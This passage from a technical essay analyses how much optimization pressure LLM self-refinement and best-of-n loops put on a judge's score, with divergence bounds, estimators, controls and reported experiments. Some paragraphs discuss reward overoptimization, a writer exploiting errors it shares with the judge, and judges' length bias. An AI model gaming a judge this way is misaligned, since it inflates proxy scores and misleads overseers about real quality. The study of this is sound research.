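The experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the claim that detailed critiques help, but it does not isolate the effect of locating the fault. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with reinforcement learning, then selected the 29% of training questions that it got wrong in all four attempts. When told only that its solution was incorrect, the model corrected 2.1% of its answers. It corrected 36.5% of the answers that came with a usable step-by-step critique from GPT-4o. The sample critique in the paper also outlines the right method and states the final answer, so some of the improvement may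 come from seeing a stronger model's solution.

Adding the correct final answer to the bare verdict did not help, and the model corrected only 2.0%. This is surprising because the test compared final answers, so the model could have passed by copying the one it was given.

### A writer who already knows the judge

In self-refinement the writer and the judge are the same model, so the writer may know the judge's tastes before any feedback arrives. The information bound then covers only part of the gain. With $\bar\mu$ for the base policy's average expected score, the full gain is

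$$\mathbb{E}[r(Y)] - \bar\mu \;=\; \big(\mathbb{E}[\mu(Y)] - \bar\mu\big) + \mathbb{E}[r(Y) - \mu(Y)].$$

Only the last term must stay below $\sigma\sqrt{2I}$. The term in brackets is what the writer gains by choosing texts that it already predicts the judge will score highly, and the amount of feedback does not limit this gain. The data limit from Aouad and colleagues fails for the same reason, since it assumes a base policy that carries no information about the reward.

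Suppose the writer of the ten-feature notice has learned all ten of the judge's preferences but doesn't apply them in its first drafts, because the landlord's request doesn't mention a judge. An instruction such as "improve this so that it gets full marks" could then produce a perfect notice in one rewrite. The instruction is the same whatever the judge's preferences are, so it carries no information about the reward. The score still rises by 5 points, and the answers move 6.9 nats from the base policy. Only one base-policy draft in 1,024 scores as well, which is 10 bits of optimization pressure.

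If the writer knows eight of the ten preferences, it can gain 4 points without feedback and needs only 1.4 nats of information for the last point. If it knows all ten, only one judge is possible, so $I$ is zero and all 6.9 nats fall into the term for movement that doesn't depend on feedback, even though every nat raises the score.

The writer may have more information about the judge's assessment than the scores contain. Haldar and colleagues found such information inside judge models, and a writer with the same weights might be able to use it, though they did not test this. The writer could raise its score by exploiting errors it shares with the judge as easily as by making real improvements.

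A model can know a judge's stated criteria without knowing which outputs the judge will prefer. Lee and colleagues gave a model the judge's full rubric and had it write code to draw four subjects in five styles. They compared the best of these pictures with the results of five rounds of feedback. The refined pictures won more than half of the comparisons in 19 of the 20 combinations of subject and style, and exactly half in the other. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a model being able to recognise a better picture more easily than it can produce one. The same judge guided the refinement and decided the winners, so the results show a higher proxy reward but not necessarily better pictures.

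The ceiling based on divergence still holds for a writer who knows the judge's preferences. For the perfect notice, it limits the gain to 5.9 points, whether the writer learned the ten preferences from critiques or knew them from the start.

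## Estimating a loop's pressure from its outputs

We could calculate the 6.9 nats for the perfect notice by hand because it had only ten features. Real answers have no such list of features, so researchers have to estimate a loop's movement from a sample of its runs. For long answers, most methods give only an upper or a lower bound on the marginal divergence, and the two bounds can be hundreds of nats apart.

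### Scoring the last rewrite

Averaging the log ratio from the two scoring passes estimates the conditional divergence, which is an upper bound on the marginal divergence. But the average is noisy, and a small sample can make it negative, although a true KL divergence never is.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) presents an estimator that reduces the noise without generating more text. At each position in an answer, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but the log ratio uses only the probabilities of the token that appears in the answer. The estimator uses the probabilities of all the tokens to compute the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position, then adds up the results. The estimate remains unbiased, is never negative, and has at most the variance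 of the plain average.

One test compared GPT-2 before and after training to write positive film reviews. The divergence between the two versions was 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the new estimator cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, a reduction that would otherwise take about twice as many samples. A popular alternative adds the inverse of the probability ratio, minus one, to each log ratio. This correction averages zero in theory, but only because of rare samples where the inverse ratio is very large. In the test, the alternative gave an estimate of 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54.

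In a refinement loop, the drafts and critiques also vary from run to run. The new estimator does not remove that noise or reduce the bias from copying.

If the model reasons before it answers, two passes over the answer alone would give the answer's probability without any reasoning. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this from the answer's probability with reasoning. Researchers can instead score the reasoning and the answer together, which still gives an upper bound but also counts changes in the reasoning that did not change the answer.

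If the answers are short, researchers can count how often each one occurs. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) does this to estimate how a partial chain of reasoning affects a model's answer, sampling many continuations and extracting the final answer from each. Researchers could do the same for a loop and its base policy to estimate the marginal divergence between their extracted answers, without using token probabilities. But as *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) notes, an answer can also be a program or a proof. Counting fails for these because almost every sample is a different text.

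### Averaging over other histories

The conditional divergence uses only the history that produced the answer, so adding other histories should bring it closer to the marginal divergence. A researcher can run the loop $K$ more times on the same request, stop before the last rewrite, and score the original answer after each new history. With $h_0$ for the true history, the estimate of the answer's probability is

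$$\hat q(y) = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} q(y \mid h_k).$$

The average of $\ln\big(\hat q(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)$ is still an upper bound on the marginal divergence. *Semi-Implicit Variational Inference* (2018) proves that bounds of this kind tighten as $K$ grows and reach the true value in the limit. In the example where a critic asks for the hours of a water shut-off, the conditional divergence is 0.69 nats and the marginal divergence is 0.63. Using one extra history lowers the bound to 0.65.

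Extra histories help much less with long answers. The true history contributes one of the $K+1$ terms, and the others cannot be negative, so

$$\hat q(y) \;\ge\; \frac{q(y \mid h_0)}{K+1}.$$

The bound therefore falls by at most $\ln(K+1)$, which is 4.6 nats for 99 extra histories. If the loop copies its 400-token drafts, the original answer is extremely unlikely given the other histories, because they contain different drafts. The bound then falls only from 400 nats to 395.4, although the true value is zero.

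Averaging over only the other histories gives a lower bound instead. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole et al., 2019) uses the two versions to bound mutual information from above and below. For a loop that copies, though, the lower bound is far below zero, so the range between the bounds is too wide to be useful.

The extra histories contribute so little because the loop generates them without regard to the answer. Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds*, treat this as a problem of importance sampling. In a refinement loop, that would mean drawing histories from a distribution $g(h \mid y)$ that guesses what led to the answer, then weighting each guess to correct for the way it was chosen:

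$$q(y) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim g(\cdot \mid y)}\left[\frac{q(h)\,q(y \mid h)}{g(h \mid y)}\right].$$

For the loop that copies its draft, the right guess is that the draft was the same as the final answer. Then $q(h) = \pi_0(y)$ and the other two probabilities are 1, so a single guess gives $q(y) = \pi_0(y)$ and a divergence of zero.

For a real loop, a model could try to reconstruct a likely draft and critique from the final answer. The reconstructions would have to be good, because Brekelmans and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the divergence between the true distribution of drafts and critiques and the reconstructed one. Their method moves from poor reconstructions to good ones through many intermediate distributions. It gave tight estimates for image generators, but drafts and critiques are harder to change in small steps.

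A loop that runs long enough might settle into a distribution that no longer depends on its history. *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (Gideoni and Gal, 2026) interprets some loops that repeatedly rewrite a text and keep the best version as approximate sampling from a distribution proportional to a power of the reward. This interpretation assumes the model is as likely to turn text A into text B as B into A. Refinement breaks that assumption if the critic repeatedly asks the model to add hours, because rewrites will add hours much more often than they remove them. Most refinement loops also stop after a few rounds, so they may not run long enough to settle.

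### Lower bounds from samples

A researcher who has only the texts can train a classifier to distinguish the loop's answers from base-policy drafts. Let $f(y)$ be the classifier's log odds that $y$ came from the loop, after training on equal numbers of each. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q[f(y)] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{f(y)}\right].$$

This is the Donsker–Varadhan bound, and it holds for any bounded function $f$. A poor classifier lowers the bound but doesn't invalidate it. The last term is hard to estimate because it averages an exponential over base-policy drafts. A few drafts that look just like the loop's answers can dominate that average, and a sample may contain none of them.

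*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proved that no other method avoids this problem if it can only sample from the base policy. Suppose that none of $N$ base-policy drafts resembles the loop's answers. The base policy might still write such answers one time in $N$, because a sample of $N$ drafts would miss them at least a quarter of the time, and the divergence would then be at most $\ln N$. A lower bound that is reliable for every possible distribution is therefore of little use for measuring divergences above $\ln N$, even if the researcher knows the loop's distribution exactly. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the same limit for $N$ samples each from the loop and the base policy.

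The loop that translates every answer into French is 13.8 nats from its base policy, and a classifier can recognise French perfectly. But if none of 10,000 base-policy drafts is in French, the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which implies a divergence of at least 8.1 nats. Establishing a divergence of 20 nats would take at least 485 million drafts.

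Some methods produce larger estimates by dropping the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos tested six on artificial data with a true mutual information of 106 nats, using 128 samples per training step. The estimates ranged from 4.9 to 62 nats, even though they had tuned each method to get as close as possible to the true value.

Access to the base policy's token probabilities removes the limit. For any distribution $r$,

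$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\ln\frac{r(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\ln\frac{r(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

The right side is an ordinary average over the loop's answers, so a modest sample can establish a divergence of hundreds of nats. On the artificial data, a related method that fits probability distributions to the samples gave 104 nats.

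Samples do not give a matching upper bound on the divergence. That would require a lower bound on the entropy of the loop's answers, and McAllester and Stratos proved that $N$ samples can guarantee only about $2\ln N$ nats of entropy, or about 18 nats for 10,000 answers. If a loop's answers had exactly the base policy's distribution, with an entropy of 400 nats, the best guaranteed upper bound on its divergence would still be about 380 nats, although the true divergence is zero.

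### Fine-tuning a model on the refined answers

A natural choice for $r$ is a copy of the base model, fine-tuned to write the loop's final answers directly from the request. The researcher computes the probability of new answers from the loop under both the fine-tuned and the original model, then averages the log ratio of the two. The fine-tuned model sees no drafts or critiques, so copying from them does not inflate the estimate. If the loop only copies its first draft, its answers are samples from the base model, so fine-tuning barely changes the model and the estimate is close to zero.

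The answers used for scoring must be separate from the training answers, which the model may have memorised. Even then, the bound can be too low because the fine-tuned model imitates the loop imperfectly. An error of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 4 nats over 400 tokens, enough to hide a real shift of 3 nats.

Researchers can test the method by fine-tuning on the base policy's own drafts, which should give a result near zero. McAllester and Stratos ran a similar test on pairs of related news articles. They estimated the mutual information at 120 bits for the real pairs and −2.4 bits after shuffling the pairs.

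Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on refined summaries of Reddit posts, but they measured the divergence of the fine-tuned model itself. They sampled 2,000 texts of 64 tokens from it and compared each text's probability under the fine-tuned and original models. They did the same for models trained on first drafts and on human summaries.

| Summaries used for fine-tuning | Divergence of the fine-tuned model from GPT-3 (nats) | Average negative log-likelihood of the summaries under GPT-3 |
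|---|---|---|
| Refinements | 1.10 ± 0.06 | 1.37 |
| First drafts | 0.83 ± 0.08 | 1.19 |
| Human summaries | 0.55 ± 0.01 | 1.61 |

Training on refinements moved GPT-3 twice as far as training on human summaries did. This surprised the researchers, who had expected refinements to be closer to what the model already wrote. Their discussion ranks human summaries second by distance moved, but their figures put human summaries last, with the divergence measured in either direction.

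The human summaries were the least likely under GPT-3, yet training on them moved the model least. How far fine-tuning moves a model is therefore a poor guide to how far its training texts are from the base policy. This may be because the model learned the human summaries less well. When each model was tested on new summaries of the kind it was trained on, the one trained on human summaries had a significantly higher loss than the one trained on refinements.

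The 1.10 nats do not measure the divergence of a refinement loop, for several reasons. The researchers sampled from an empty prompt instead of a Reddit post, so the figure describes a change in GPT-3's general writing. FeedME, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, wrote the drafts and the refinements, so some of the movement comes from the difference between FeedME and GPT-3, judging by the 0.83 nats for first drafts. People wrote the critiques, and FeedME chose the best of five refinements. The paper lists 3.17 nats for best-of-64 alongside these results, but that number comes from the formula and measures movement away from FeedME's summaries of a given post.

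### Win rates and the best-of-n equivalent

All these methods also count changes in the answers that don't affect the judge's score. To measure only the change in scores, a researcher can have the judge score a sample of the loop's answers and a sample of base-policy drafts, then estimate the KL divergence between the two score distributions. The true value of this divergence is a lower bound on the marginal divergence.

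Small samples bias this estimate upwards. With ten possible marks and samples of 200 drafts and 200 loop outputs, it averages about 0.05 nats even when the two distributions are identical. If a loop output receives a mark that no sampled draft received, the estimate is infinite unless the researcher merges marks or smooths the counts.

A win rate is easier to estimate. Best-of-n beats a fresh base-policy draft with probability $w = n/(n+1)$ when there are no ties. Solving for $n$ gives the best-of-n equivalent of a loop with win rate $w$:

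$$n = \frac{w}{1-w}.$$

| Win rate by the judge's scores | Best-of-n equivalent | Divergence of that best-of-n (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 9 | 1.31 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.00 |
| 99% | 99 | 3.61 |

A loop's best-of-n equivalent can be fractional, since Beirami and colleagues extend the best-of-n distribution to any real $n \geq 1$. A loop with a win rate below 50% has no equivalent, because it lowers the score.

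The last column is also very close to the minimum divergence for each win rate. A win rate is an average rank, so the policy that reaches it with the least divergence is the exponentially reweighted one, with rank as the reward. That policy needs 1.996 nats for a 95% win rate, and best-of-19 needs 1.997. For a 75% win rate, the figures are 0.41 and 0.43 nats. A loop that wins 95% of the time has therefore moved at least 2.0 nats, and possibly much further in ways that don't affect the score.

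The comparison must use a fresh draft, not the one the loop started from. A loop that corrects one spelling mistake in every draft could beat its own first draft every time, but it would beat a fresh draft only slightly more than half the time.

Ties limit the best-of-n equivalent that the formula can give. If one in ten base-policy drafts gets the top mark, a loop that always gets it wins 95% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. The formula then gives n = 19, although best-of-19, unlike the loop, misses the top mark about 14% of the time. It is safer to simulate best-of-n with stored drafts and the same judge, and to note when the loop has reached the top of the scale.

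Averaging win rates over prompts can also make the pressure look smaller than it is. If a loop wins 99% of the time on half the prompts and 50% on the rest, the pooled win rate is 74.5%. That corresponds to best-of-2.9 and a divergence of 0.41 nats, whereas calculating the divergence for each prompt and then averaging gives 1.8 nats.

A high win rate gives a precise estimate of the equivalent number of drafts only if the sample is large. With 380 wins in 400 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 30 drafts.

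Short answers require a different conversion to nats, because best-of-n often draws the same answer repeatedly. Beirami and colleagues proved that its divergence is at most the average of

$$\ln\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the base policy's probability for the answer that best-of-n returns. For long answers, the expression can be almost one nat too high. Beirami and colleagues also propose a tighter estimator, which they believe is an upper bound on average but have only checked numerically.

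### Blind rewriting and shuffled scores

A researcher can't tell from a win rate whether the feedback caused the improvement. To test this, they can use a control called blind rewriting, which keeps the same number of rounds but replaces the critique and score with a neutral instruction.

Scheurer and colleagues included a one-round version in their experiment on summaries. Human raters compared each rewrite with the first draft and checked whether the rewrite fixed the most important problem identified in the critique.

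| Method | Win rate over the first draft | Fixed the most important problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting without feedback | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Rewriting with feedback | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Rewriting with feedback, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

Blind rewriting raised the win rate above 50% by about two-thirds as much as rewriting with feedback did. The 4.5-point difference is small given standard errors of about 2 points on each win rate. The effect on the specific problem is much clearer, which shows that the feedback did direct the rewrites. People judged these comparisons, so the win rates measure gold reward, not pressure on a judge's score. Each rewrite was also compared with its own first draft, so the best-of-n formula does not apply.

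In self-refinement, rewriting without feedback can itself put pressure on the score, because the writer may already tend to produce what the judge scores highly. Using this blind loop as a control therefore isolates only the effect of the feedback. Researchers can measure that effect by having the judge compare the full loop's answers with independent answers from the blind loop. If the full loop wins 80% of the time, the feedback had the same effect as choosing the best of four blind rewrites.

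Another control is to show the writer each draft with the score of a different draft for the same request. The prompts keep the same format and mix of scores. If the judge's ratings of the final answers rise as much as they did with the correct scores, the writer was not using the information in the scores.

When a program uses the score to choose a draft, the researcher should shuffle the scores for that step separately. The loop then returns one of its drafts at random, which removes the selection but keeps the rewriting.

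Shuffled feedback can do harm, as mismatched critiques did in the molecule-design experiment by Lee and colleagues. Comparing real scores only with shuffled ones could therefore exaggerate the benefit of real scores, so a study also needs the blind control.

### What a study should report

The choice of method depends mainly on access to token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide for user-supplied text.

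| Method | Needs token probabilities | What it gives for the marginal divergence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scoring passes | Yes | Upper bound | Copied text inflates it |
| Averaging over other histories | Yes | Upper or lower bound | Barely helps when drafts are mostly copied |
| Fine-tuned model, scored on new answers | Yes | Lower bound | Too low if the model imitates the loop poorly |
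| Counting extracted answers | No | Direct estimate for short answers | Long answers almost never repeat |
| Classifier | No | Lower bound | Guarantees at most about $\ln N$ |
| Score distributions or win rate | No | Lower bound, from movement in the score alone | Ties and small samples |

A study of any loop can report how often the loop's outputs beat fresh drafts from the base policy, as scored by the loop's own judge. The study should give the best-of-n equivalent with a confidence interval, the rule for ties, and the variation between prompts. Reporting the same figures for blind rewriting and shuffled scores would show how much of the pressure came from the feedback. Readers also need the base policy's exact prompt and sampling settings, the number of rounds, and the rule for choosing the final draft.

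The study should measure the gold reward on the same answers, because the judge's win rate can rise through overoptimization as well as real improvement. If token probabilities are available, it should also report the upper bound from the two scoring passes, the lower bound from a fine-tuned model, and the share of each answer that the loop copied from its previous draft. It should state whether each divergence is marginal or conditional, since a figure of 142 nats means little otherwise.

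## How far loops move in practice, with and without selection

Most experiments on refinement loops report edits, accuracy or reward scores instead of divergences. These figures still bound how far a loop has moved and how much of that movement raised a score. Loops that only rewrite tend to settle within a few rounds and barely change external measures of quality, while those that also select drafts by score can move much further.

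### Rewriting until the text stops changing

Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers and had it revise each one ten times. Every prompt contained the paper's title, the current version of the abstract, and a request to improve clarity and concision without changing any claim or number. The loop included no critique, score or record of earlier versions. They measured the size of each revision by its normalized edit distance, which is the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version.

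At temperature zero, a setting that makes the model choose its most likely token each time, the first revision changed 5.9% of the text on average and the tenth changed 0.03%. Every abstract came back unchanged at some point, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, 94% did so, after 4.7 rounds on average, and the size of the edits closely followed

$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923\,t} + 0.0070,$$

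where $t$ is zero for the first revision. The part of the edit above the floor of 0.7% shrinks by about 60% each round. In an abstract of 1,500 characters, the floor is about ten characters per round, enough to swap one word for another.

If the model returns a text unchanged at temperature zero, the next prompt is identical, so the text should never change again. But 8% of the abstracts changed in the final round, so temperature zero had not removed all randomness.

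The prompt also told GPT-5.5 to leave good sentences alone and avoid needless paraphrasing, which probably sped up convergence. Other kinds of rewriting may never settle. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model repeatedly refactored code and, with some prompts, alternated between a few variants. It also describes an experiment in which models passed texts along a chain, and the texts' toxicity, positivity and difficulty converged towards stable values.

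### What edit distance leaves out

Edit distance measures how much a text differs from its previous version, while optimization pressure depends on how the final answers and their scores differ from the base policy's. A loop that discards its draft each round and writes a new one keeps making large edits and never converges. Yet its answers have exactly the base policy's distribution, so it puts no pressure on any score.

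A small edit can also shift the distribution of answers a lot. Adding "from nine until noon" to a 400-character notice changes about 5% of the text. If one first draft in ten gives the hours and every final draft does, the distribution has moved 2.3 nats, and a judge who prefers notices that give the hours will reward the change.

Shrinking edits show when further rounds have stopped adding pressure, but not how much pressure the earlier rounds added. Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare versions of ten abstracts. The average conciseness score rose from 3.9 out of 5 for the originals to 4.2 after one revision and 5.0 after ten, so the later edits, though smaller, together raised the score more than the first revision did. Every abstract ended with full marks for clarity, conciseness and style, so the scale could not record further gains.

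People wrote the original abstracts, so the first edits moved the text away from human prose. The revisions may have brought it closer to what GPT-5.5 would have written by itself, in which case the text was moving towards the base policy even as the edits accumulated.

Tao and colleagues found evidence of such a drift in models' explanations of their answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions. They converted the explanations into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and measured how far each one was from the average of several fresh explanations from the same model. All five models' revised explanations were closer to this average than their first ones. Human annotators' explanations moved slightly away from it.

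Moving towards the centre of the base policy still creates some divergence, because it narrows the distribution. If answers varied along a single bell curve and revision halved its width, the divergence would be 0.32 nats, even though the average answer stayed the same.

### Repeated revision without feedback

To see whether more rounds help, Tao and colleagues ran up to five passes on the mathematics questions with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, measuring the change in the log probability of the correct answer after each pass. After the first revision, the gain was close to zero whether a model revised its own answer, compared two of its own answers, or saw an answer from the other model. Seeing a stronger model's answer sometimes helped, but only in the first revision. Newer models did not benefit from a second pass either. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.1%, and GPT-5-mini's from 96.8%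 to 96.4%.

Revising without outside information can reduce a model's uncertainty about the answer when more thinking can solve the problem, although Tao and colleagues argue that it cannot. The statement of a mathematics problem already determines its answer, and a second pass gives the model more computation to find it. For example, *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers to the 2024 AIME when it refined them without feedback.

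Improvements of that size were rare on the researchers' own benchmark, which has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, from mathematics to law essays. Each problem comes with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets all of them. The researchers tested 34 models over five turns, with different amounts of feedback.

| Model | Feedback after each turn | Passed at turn 1 | Passed at turn 5 |
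|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 29.5% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The whole checklist | 29.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The criteria it had failed | 29.5% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | None | 18.7% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | The criteria it had failed | 18.7% | 98.4% |

Without feedback, scores changed by between -2.5 and +2.6 points over five turns. Most models stopped on their own after three or four turns, long before their answers met the checklist. When the prompt listed only half the criteria, models fixed the faults those criteria covered but struggled with the rest.

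These pass rates give a minimum for the average divergence, just as score distributions do. For Claude Opus 4.1, the minimum is 1.57 nats with the failed criteria as feedback and 0.001 nats without feedback. Both figures may miss some movement, since gains on some problems can cancel losses on others. Even so, revision without feedback put almost no net pressure on the checklist score. It may have put more on the model's own preferences, which the benchmark did not measure.

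The result is similar for everyday requests. In *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Synergistic Training-Inference Optimization*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) had several models refine answers to 256 prompts and scored each round with a reward model. None of the three refinement instructions they used produced a clear upward trend, and some models' scores fell.

Zeng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to turn poor answers into better ones, and the reward for its answers then rose from round to round. This worked best when the prompt included only the latest answer. When the prompt included every earlier answer, the reward rose at first and then fell. Whether rewriting is aimed at a score therefore depends partly on the model's training, even when the prompt includes no feedback.

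### Repeated attempts by newer models

Repeated attempts brought larger gains in a test of frontier models, but much of the gain depended on choosing the right attempt afterwards. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, submit answers repeatedly within one long run. In one condition, the models received only an acknowledgement of each submission. In the other, they were told whether the answer was correct or, on the medical benchmark HealthBench, what it scored.

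| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) | Submissions for 90% of the gain, without and with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 and 3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 and 5 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 and 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 and 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 and 13 |

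A task counts as solved in these results if any submission was correct. In the condition without feedback, this amounts to adding a perfect selector after the run. A model that ignored its earlier attempts and guessed afresh each time would also show a gain, so the results do not establish that rewriting improved the answers.

When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the last submission, success rates without feedback fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models reached good answers and then made them worse. Success rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

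### Test-Time Preference Optimization

The next step is to use a score inside the loop. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, combined a reward model with written critiques from the writer. Their procedure works as follows:

1. The model writes $N$ answers, five by default. The reward model scores them, and the program stores the answers with their scores.
2. The program shows the model the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in the store. The model explains why the first is better and what could still improve.
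3. The model turns this critique into a list of suggestions.
4. The model writes $N$ new answers that follow the suggestions, and the program scores and stores them.
5. After $D$ rounds of steps 2 to 4, the program returns the highest-scoring answer in the store.

With two rounds of five, the reward model scores 15 answers. The writer is told only which answers ranked highest and lowest, not their scores. In the first round, there are 20 possible pairs of best and worst answers. In the second, either may stay the same or be replaced by one of the five new answers, which gives 31 possible pairs. The program then returns either the previous best answer or one of the last five, which gives six possibilities. The reward model's scores can therefore affect the outcome in at most $20 \times 31 \times 6 = 3{,}720$ ways, or 8.2 nats.

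Choosing the best of 60 independent drafts uses at most $\ln 60$, or 4.1 nats of information. For a writer that starts with no knowledge of the reward, the information bound $\sigma\sqrt{2I}$ limits the gain to 4.1 standard deviations for the loop and 2.9 for best-of-60. The loop has a higher limit with a quarter as many answers because it uses the scores to decide what to write next.

In a comparison judged by GPT-4, the loop with 15 answers beat best-of-30 in 65.2% of cases and best-of-60 in 57.5%. If GPT-4's preferences matched the reward model's, best-of-$n$ would beat best-of-$m$ with probability $n/(n+m)$, so these win rates would correspond to best-of-$n$ with $n$ of about 56 and 81. These estimates are rough because neither method optimized GPT-4's judgments and the test used few prompts. The count of 15 answers also excludes the two critiques and two lists of suggestions that the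 loop had to generate.

More rounds could make up for fewer answers per round. Li and colleagues reached similar reward scores with two rounds of 15 answers, three rounds of 10 and four rounds of 5. Including the initial drafts, these settings used 45, 40 and 25 answers in total.

The reward curves also show the effect of rewriting apart from selection, because each point is the average score of all the answers in a round. For models with 22 to 70 billion parameters, this average rose over the rounds, most of all in the first. The critiques therefore shifted the whole distribution of new answers towards higher reward. In a variant that refined the best answer without comparing it with the worst, the average rose less from the second round on, and already preference-trained models barely improved. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average fell over successive rounds of the full method, which the researchers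 attribute to its weaker instruction-following.

Some of the extra reward reflects real improvement. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without preference training, two rounds of five raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of math problems, from 61.8% to 71.2%. On AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers to general requests, the same model's win rate rose from 16.8% to 40.5%, but its length-corrected win rate rose only from 27.8% to 33.0%. Longer answers probably account for much of the difference, and a preference for length is a common flaw in judges.

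### Keeping only good drafts in the prompt

Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, studied reward-filtered sequential best-of-n, a loop without critiques. The model writes one answer at a time. If the reward model scores an answer above a threshold, the program adds it to the prompt for later attempts. After $n$ attempts, the program returns the highest-scoring answer.

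To explain why this should help, Yu and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of writing policies. In their account, many kinds of writer produced the training texts, but only one kind produced all the answers within each text. When a prompt contains answers, the model infers which kind of writer produced them and continues in the same way. Good answers in the prompt therefore increase the weight of the policies that tend to produce good answers.

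Imagine that a careful policy has a prior weight of 10% and solves a certain problem 40% of the time, while a careless policy has the other 90% and solves it 2% of the time. A first attempt is correct 5.8% of the time. If the model learns only whether the answers in the prompt are correct, Bayes' rule gives the following results:

| Answers in the prompt | Weight of the careful policy | Chance that the next answer is correct |
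|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5.8% |
| One wrong | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| One correct | 69% | 28% |
| Two correct | 98% | 39% |

A wrong answer makes the next attempt worse, so the loop filters its prompts. The chance of success never exceeds the careful policy's 40%, no matter how many correct answers the prompt contains.

In tests on mathematics and science questions with two small Qwen3 models, the filtered loop generally did better than both best-of-n and a loop that kept every recent answer in the prompt. On some benchmarks, the other methods caught up with more attempts. The threshold had to be strict, but not so strict that almost nothing passed. On MATH-500, with scores between 0 and 1, thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 worked about equally well, while 0.90 and 0.99 were worse. Keeping the three highest-scoring answers without a threshold was also worse, especially with few attempts, when all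 three could be wrong.

Those tests used a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution as well as its result. With a reward model that scored only whole answers, accuracy dropped slightly at large budgets, and Yu and colleagues suspect overoptimization. Their theory requires high-scoring answers to be typical of the best policy. If the reward model overrates answers typical of some other policy, the filter will put those answers in the prompt, and the model will write more of them.

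### A ceiling for mixtures of policies

The mixture model also limits how far such a loop can move. Let $p_\tau$ be the prior weight of writing policy $\tau$ and $w_\tau(h)$ its weight after the model has read the history $h$. Then

$$\pi_0(y) = \sum_\tau p_\tau\,\pi_\tau(y), \qquad \pi(y \mid h) = \sum_\tau w_\tau(h)\,\pi_\tau(y).$$

Let $p$ be the smallest prior weight. No weight can exceed 1, and $p_\tau/p$ is at least 1, so $w_\tau(h) \le p_\tau/p$ for every policy. Substituting this into the second sum gives

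$$\pi(y \mid h) \;\le\; \frac{1}{p}\sum_\tau p_\tau\,\pi_\tau(y) \;=\; \frac{\pi_0(y)}{p}.$$

However the history came about, it makes no answer more than $1/p$ times as likely as it was under the base policy.

To return a text $y$ after choosing among $n$ drafts, the loop must have written $y$ in at least one of them. The probability of that is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate drafts, so $q(y) \le n\,\pi_0(y)/p$. Taking the logarithm of $q(y)/\pi_0(y)$ and averaging gives

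$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{p} + \ln n.$$

The first term is the most the context can contribute, and the second is the most selection can contribute. If the careful policy has a weight of 10% and the loop makes 16 attempts, the ceiling is $2.3 + 2.8 = 5.1$ nats, compared with at most 1.84 nats for independent best-of-16. Without selection, the ceiling stays at 2.3 nats no matter how many rounds the loop runs. This fits the rapid levelling-off in the rewriting experiments but does not prove that a mixture caused it.

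The ceiling is useful only if the mixture has a few broad policies. If one of them writes in French and has a weight of one in a million, the ceiling from context is already 13.8 nats, exactly the distance the French loop moves. A written critique can also do more than reweight whole policies. In the example of the ten-feature notice, each critique changed a single feature, which counts as reweighting only if the mixture has a separate policy for each of the 1,024 combinations. Test-Time Preference Optimization uses critiques too, so the ceiling for a coarse mixture does not apply to it.

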